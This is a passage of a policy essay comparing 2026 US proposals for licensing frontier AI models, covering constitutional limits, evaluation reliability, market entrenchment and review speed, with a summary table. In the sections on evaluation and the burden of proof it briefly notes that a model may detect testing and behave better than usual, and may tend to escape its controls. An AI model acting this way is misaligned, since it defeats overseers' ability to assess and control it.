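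Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. It could hire experts whom a government agency can't afford and wouldn't need Congress to fund it, but it would depend on the applicants for its budget. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority regulates American stockbrokers in a similar way, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped it from expelling a firm before the Commission had reviewed the case, because the law probably doesn't allow a private body to use that much power alone. A private AI regulator might therefore need a federal official's consent before some of its refusals took effect, which would bring politicians back into individual decisions.

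Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar start from the opposite default. According to the magazine Reason, their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In German legal terms, this is a repressive ban. The list of traits has to be very precise, because developers need to know in advance what is illegal, and a vague trait could outlaw ordinary software. One advantage of a ban is that nobody has to judge whether a particular superintelligent system is safe, which may be beyond any reviewer's ability.

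### A regulator inside the Commerce Department

Part of the Commerce Department's job is to promote American business, so the three bills would make one department responsible for both promotion and safety. Congress separated those tasks for nuclear power in 1974.

The department's existing centre is not an encouraging example. A new director appointed in April 2026 was fired within days. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

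The money would help the agency, whose budget ABC News puts at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If five companies each submitted six models a year, the agency could spend only about $333,000 on each, even if it did no other work. The British budget would allow about $2.7 million per model. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that, under the blueprint it examined, a rule requiring assessment before release would bind only "in proportion to" the agency's capacity.

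Moving the regulator into an independent commission would help less than it once did, because *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves the president free to dismiss the heads of most such commissions. Congress could still give the regulator a separate budget and require it to publish its findings, with dangerous details removed. The centre stopped publishing reports without any change in the law, and a legal duty to publish would have made that harder.

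Under the SAFE draft, a cabinet secretary holds the power to block, so the government has no independent decision to override. The same is true of animal research in Britain, where the Home Secretary decides. The Secretary could take account of secret intelligence and would be publicly responsible. But the same administration wants American companies to lead the world in AI, and a Secretary who delays a popular model suffers politically at once.

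### What the US Constitution allows

Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a licensing requirement for releasing models, but they think secrecy rules for AI research are much less likely to be upheld. Both outcomes depend on how far the First Amendment protects AI.

In the leading case, Daniel Bernstein objected to needing a government licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1996 a federal judge agreed that this restrained his speech, since he was using the program to communicate ideas to other researchers. An appeals court later declined to extend this protection to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher put a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the same category as object code, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which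 engineers write and explain to each other, and probably also the text that people use models to produce, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

If the First Amendment does apply, a release licence is what Mark and Scher call an administrative prior restraint. Courts accept such restraints if the licensing scheme has clear standards and the safeguards from *Freedman*, which put the burden of proof on the government. A scheme does not need the *Freedman* safeguards if a court finds that it regulates only the time, place or manner of speech and not its content.

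Mark and Scher don't resolve a conflict over the burden of proof. They want developers to make the case, before development begins, that a model is safe, whereas the safeguards would require the government to make the case that it isn't. A law could probably put the burden on the developer for matters such as security against theft or a model's tendency to escape its controls, which are more like conduct than speech. But if the licensing authority refuses a license because a model might explain how to make a weapon, a court could well treat the refusal as a restriction on content, which faces a strict test.

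Mark and Scher think the danger of biological weapons could pass that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution, without making the government prove that an attack was imminent. But Mark and Scher suspect that some judges would find loss of control over an AI system too abstract.

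Classifying research is different because it stops people from publishing at all. The government would have to show that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". It failed in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. It succeeded in 1979 against the magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

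Mark and Scher noted in September 2025 that the government had direct evidence of the destruction a nuclear bomb causes but none of destruction by AI. The break-ins of 2026 would give it more evidence to show a judge, though hacking a company does far less damage than a hydrogen bomb. The SAFE draft's limits on the pace of development probably avoid this test, because they restrict what companies build rather than what their scientists publish.

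Mark and Scher also conclude that Congress must pass a new law before agencies can run a licensing system, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of such importance. An executive order could not by itself make the present reviews compulsory. They advise stating exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Under the MONITOR Act, for example, it would matter a great deal whether the agency must approve a model that passes every evaluation or could still refuse it.

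### Is there anything objective to measure?

The most serious objection to licensing AI is that nobody can yet test reliably whether a model is safe. In early 2024, Smith described the science of evaluation as "very much in its infancy" and noted that leading developers kept discovering abilities and safety problems in their models after deployment. Tests have improved since then, but models have also become more capable. Unlike a virus, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

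Smith replies that licences can carry conditions that don't depend on a perfect test. An inspector can check who has access to the weights, whether the company ran the required evaluations and whether it monitors the model after release. British regulation of embryo research similarly combines firm rules with judgement. These conditions don't settle the hardest case, in which a well-run company has a model that nobody understands.

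Poor tests make the choice of default more important, but don't by themselves favour either one. Under the decision rule used earlier, someone who thinks a bad release could kill millions should want inconclusive tests to lead to refusal, while someone who expects modest harm should want them to lead to approval. The MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft differ mainly on this point.

### Would licences protect the biggest companies?

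Licences cost large firms proportionately less. Suppose that getting one costs $20 million in tests, staff and lawyers. That is 0.2 per cent of the annual research budget of a company that spends $10 billion, but 20 per cent for one that spends $100 million. Smith warns that complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies. OpenAI's early support for licensing explains why people suspect that it wanted this, but doesn't prove that it did.

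The July FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that spend heavily on AI research. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, this lets smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". This approach works well only as long as dangerous models are expensive to make. A law could instead cover small developers of dangerous models and have government evaluators, like those in the SAFE draft, test the models at public expense.

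### Can a review keep up?

Smith thought speed might be the most important quality of an AI regulator. Mark and Scher think bureaucracy moves too slowly for AI, and expect the procedures agencies must follow to write rules to be the largest legal obstacle to licensing. Delays also matter more in AI than in medicine. If a model has six months before a better one replaces it, a 60-day review takes up a third of its useful life, whereas drugs stay on sale for many years.

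The SAFE draft has this problem from the start, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Suppose again that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. By the time the rules applied, developers could match the abilities of today's models with about a fifth of the computing. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem. The government could still halt a model in the meantime, because that emergency power would be available almost immediately.

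Some of the waiting is avoidable. If thirty models a year each take 60 days to review, only about five are under review at any time, which a well-funded agency could manage. Evaluators who follow a model through training can also do much of their work before it is finished, which shortens the final decision. Early meetings with sponsors seem to have helped the FDA in a similar way. Congress could write the goals and procedures into the statute and let the regulator set technical thresholds and revise them quickly. That would give the regulator a lot of discretion, and companies would be less sure what the rules will be when they finish a model.

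The table sets out the proposals of 2026, together with the reviews already under way.

| Proposal | Default for a new frontier model | Criteria | Who evaluates | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing federal reviews | Voluntary in law, but close to approval before release in practice | Many details confidential | Federal agencies | The administration, by agreement with companies |
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Evaluations under a new regulator | Independent verifiers | Regulator in the Commerce Department |
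| FRONTIER Act, revised | Release unless blocked | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers | Government can block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Release if the model meets the standards, unless blocked | Standards set by government, possibly with limits on the pace of development | Government staff inside companies | Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Release unless a court forbids it | Imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators without a licence | A court, at the government's request |
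| Hassabis's proposal | Depends on the legal force given to the standards | Standards from an industry-funded body | The industry-funded body | The body, under federal oversight |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Forbidden if superintelligent or showing a listed trait; other advanced development paused | List of "precursor" traits | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, presumably | Congress, in the statute |
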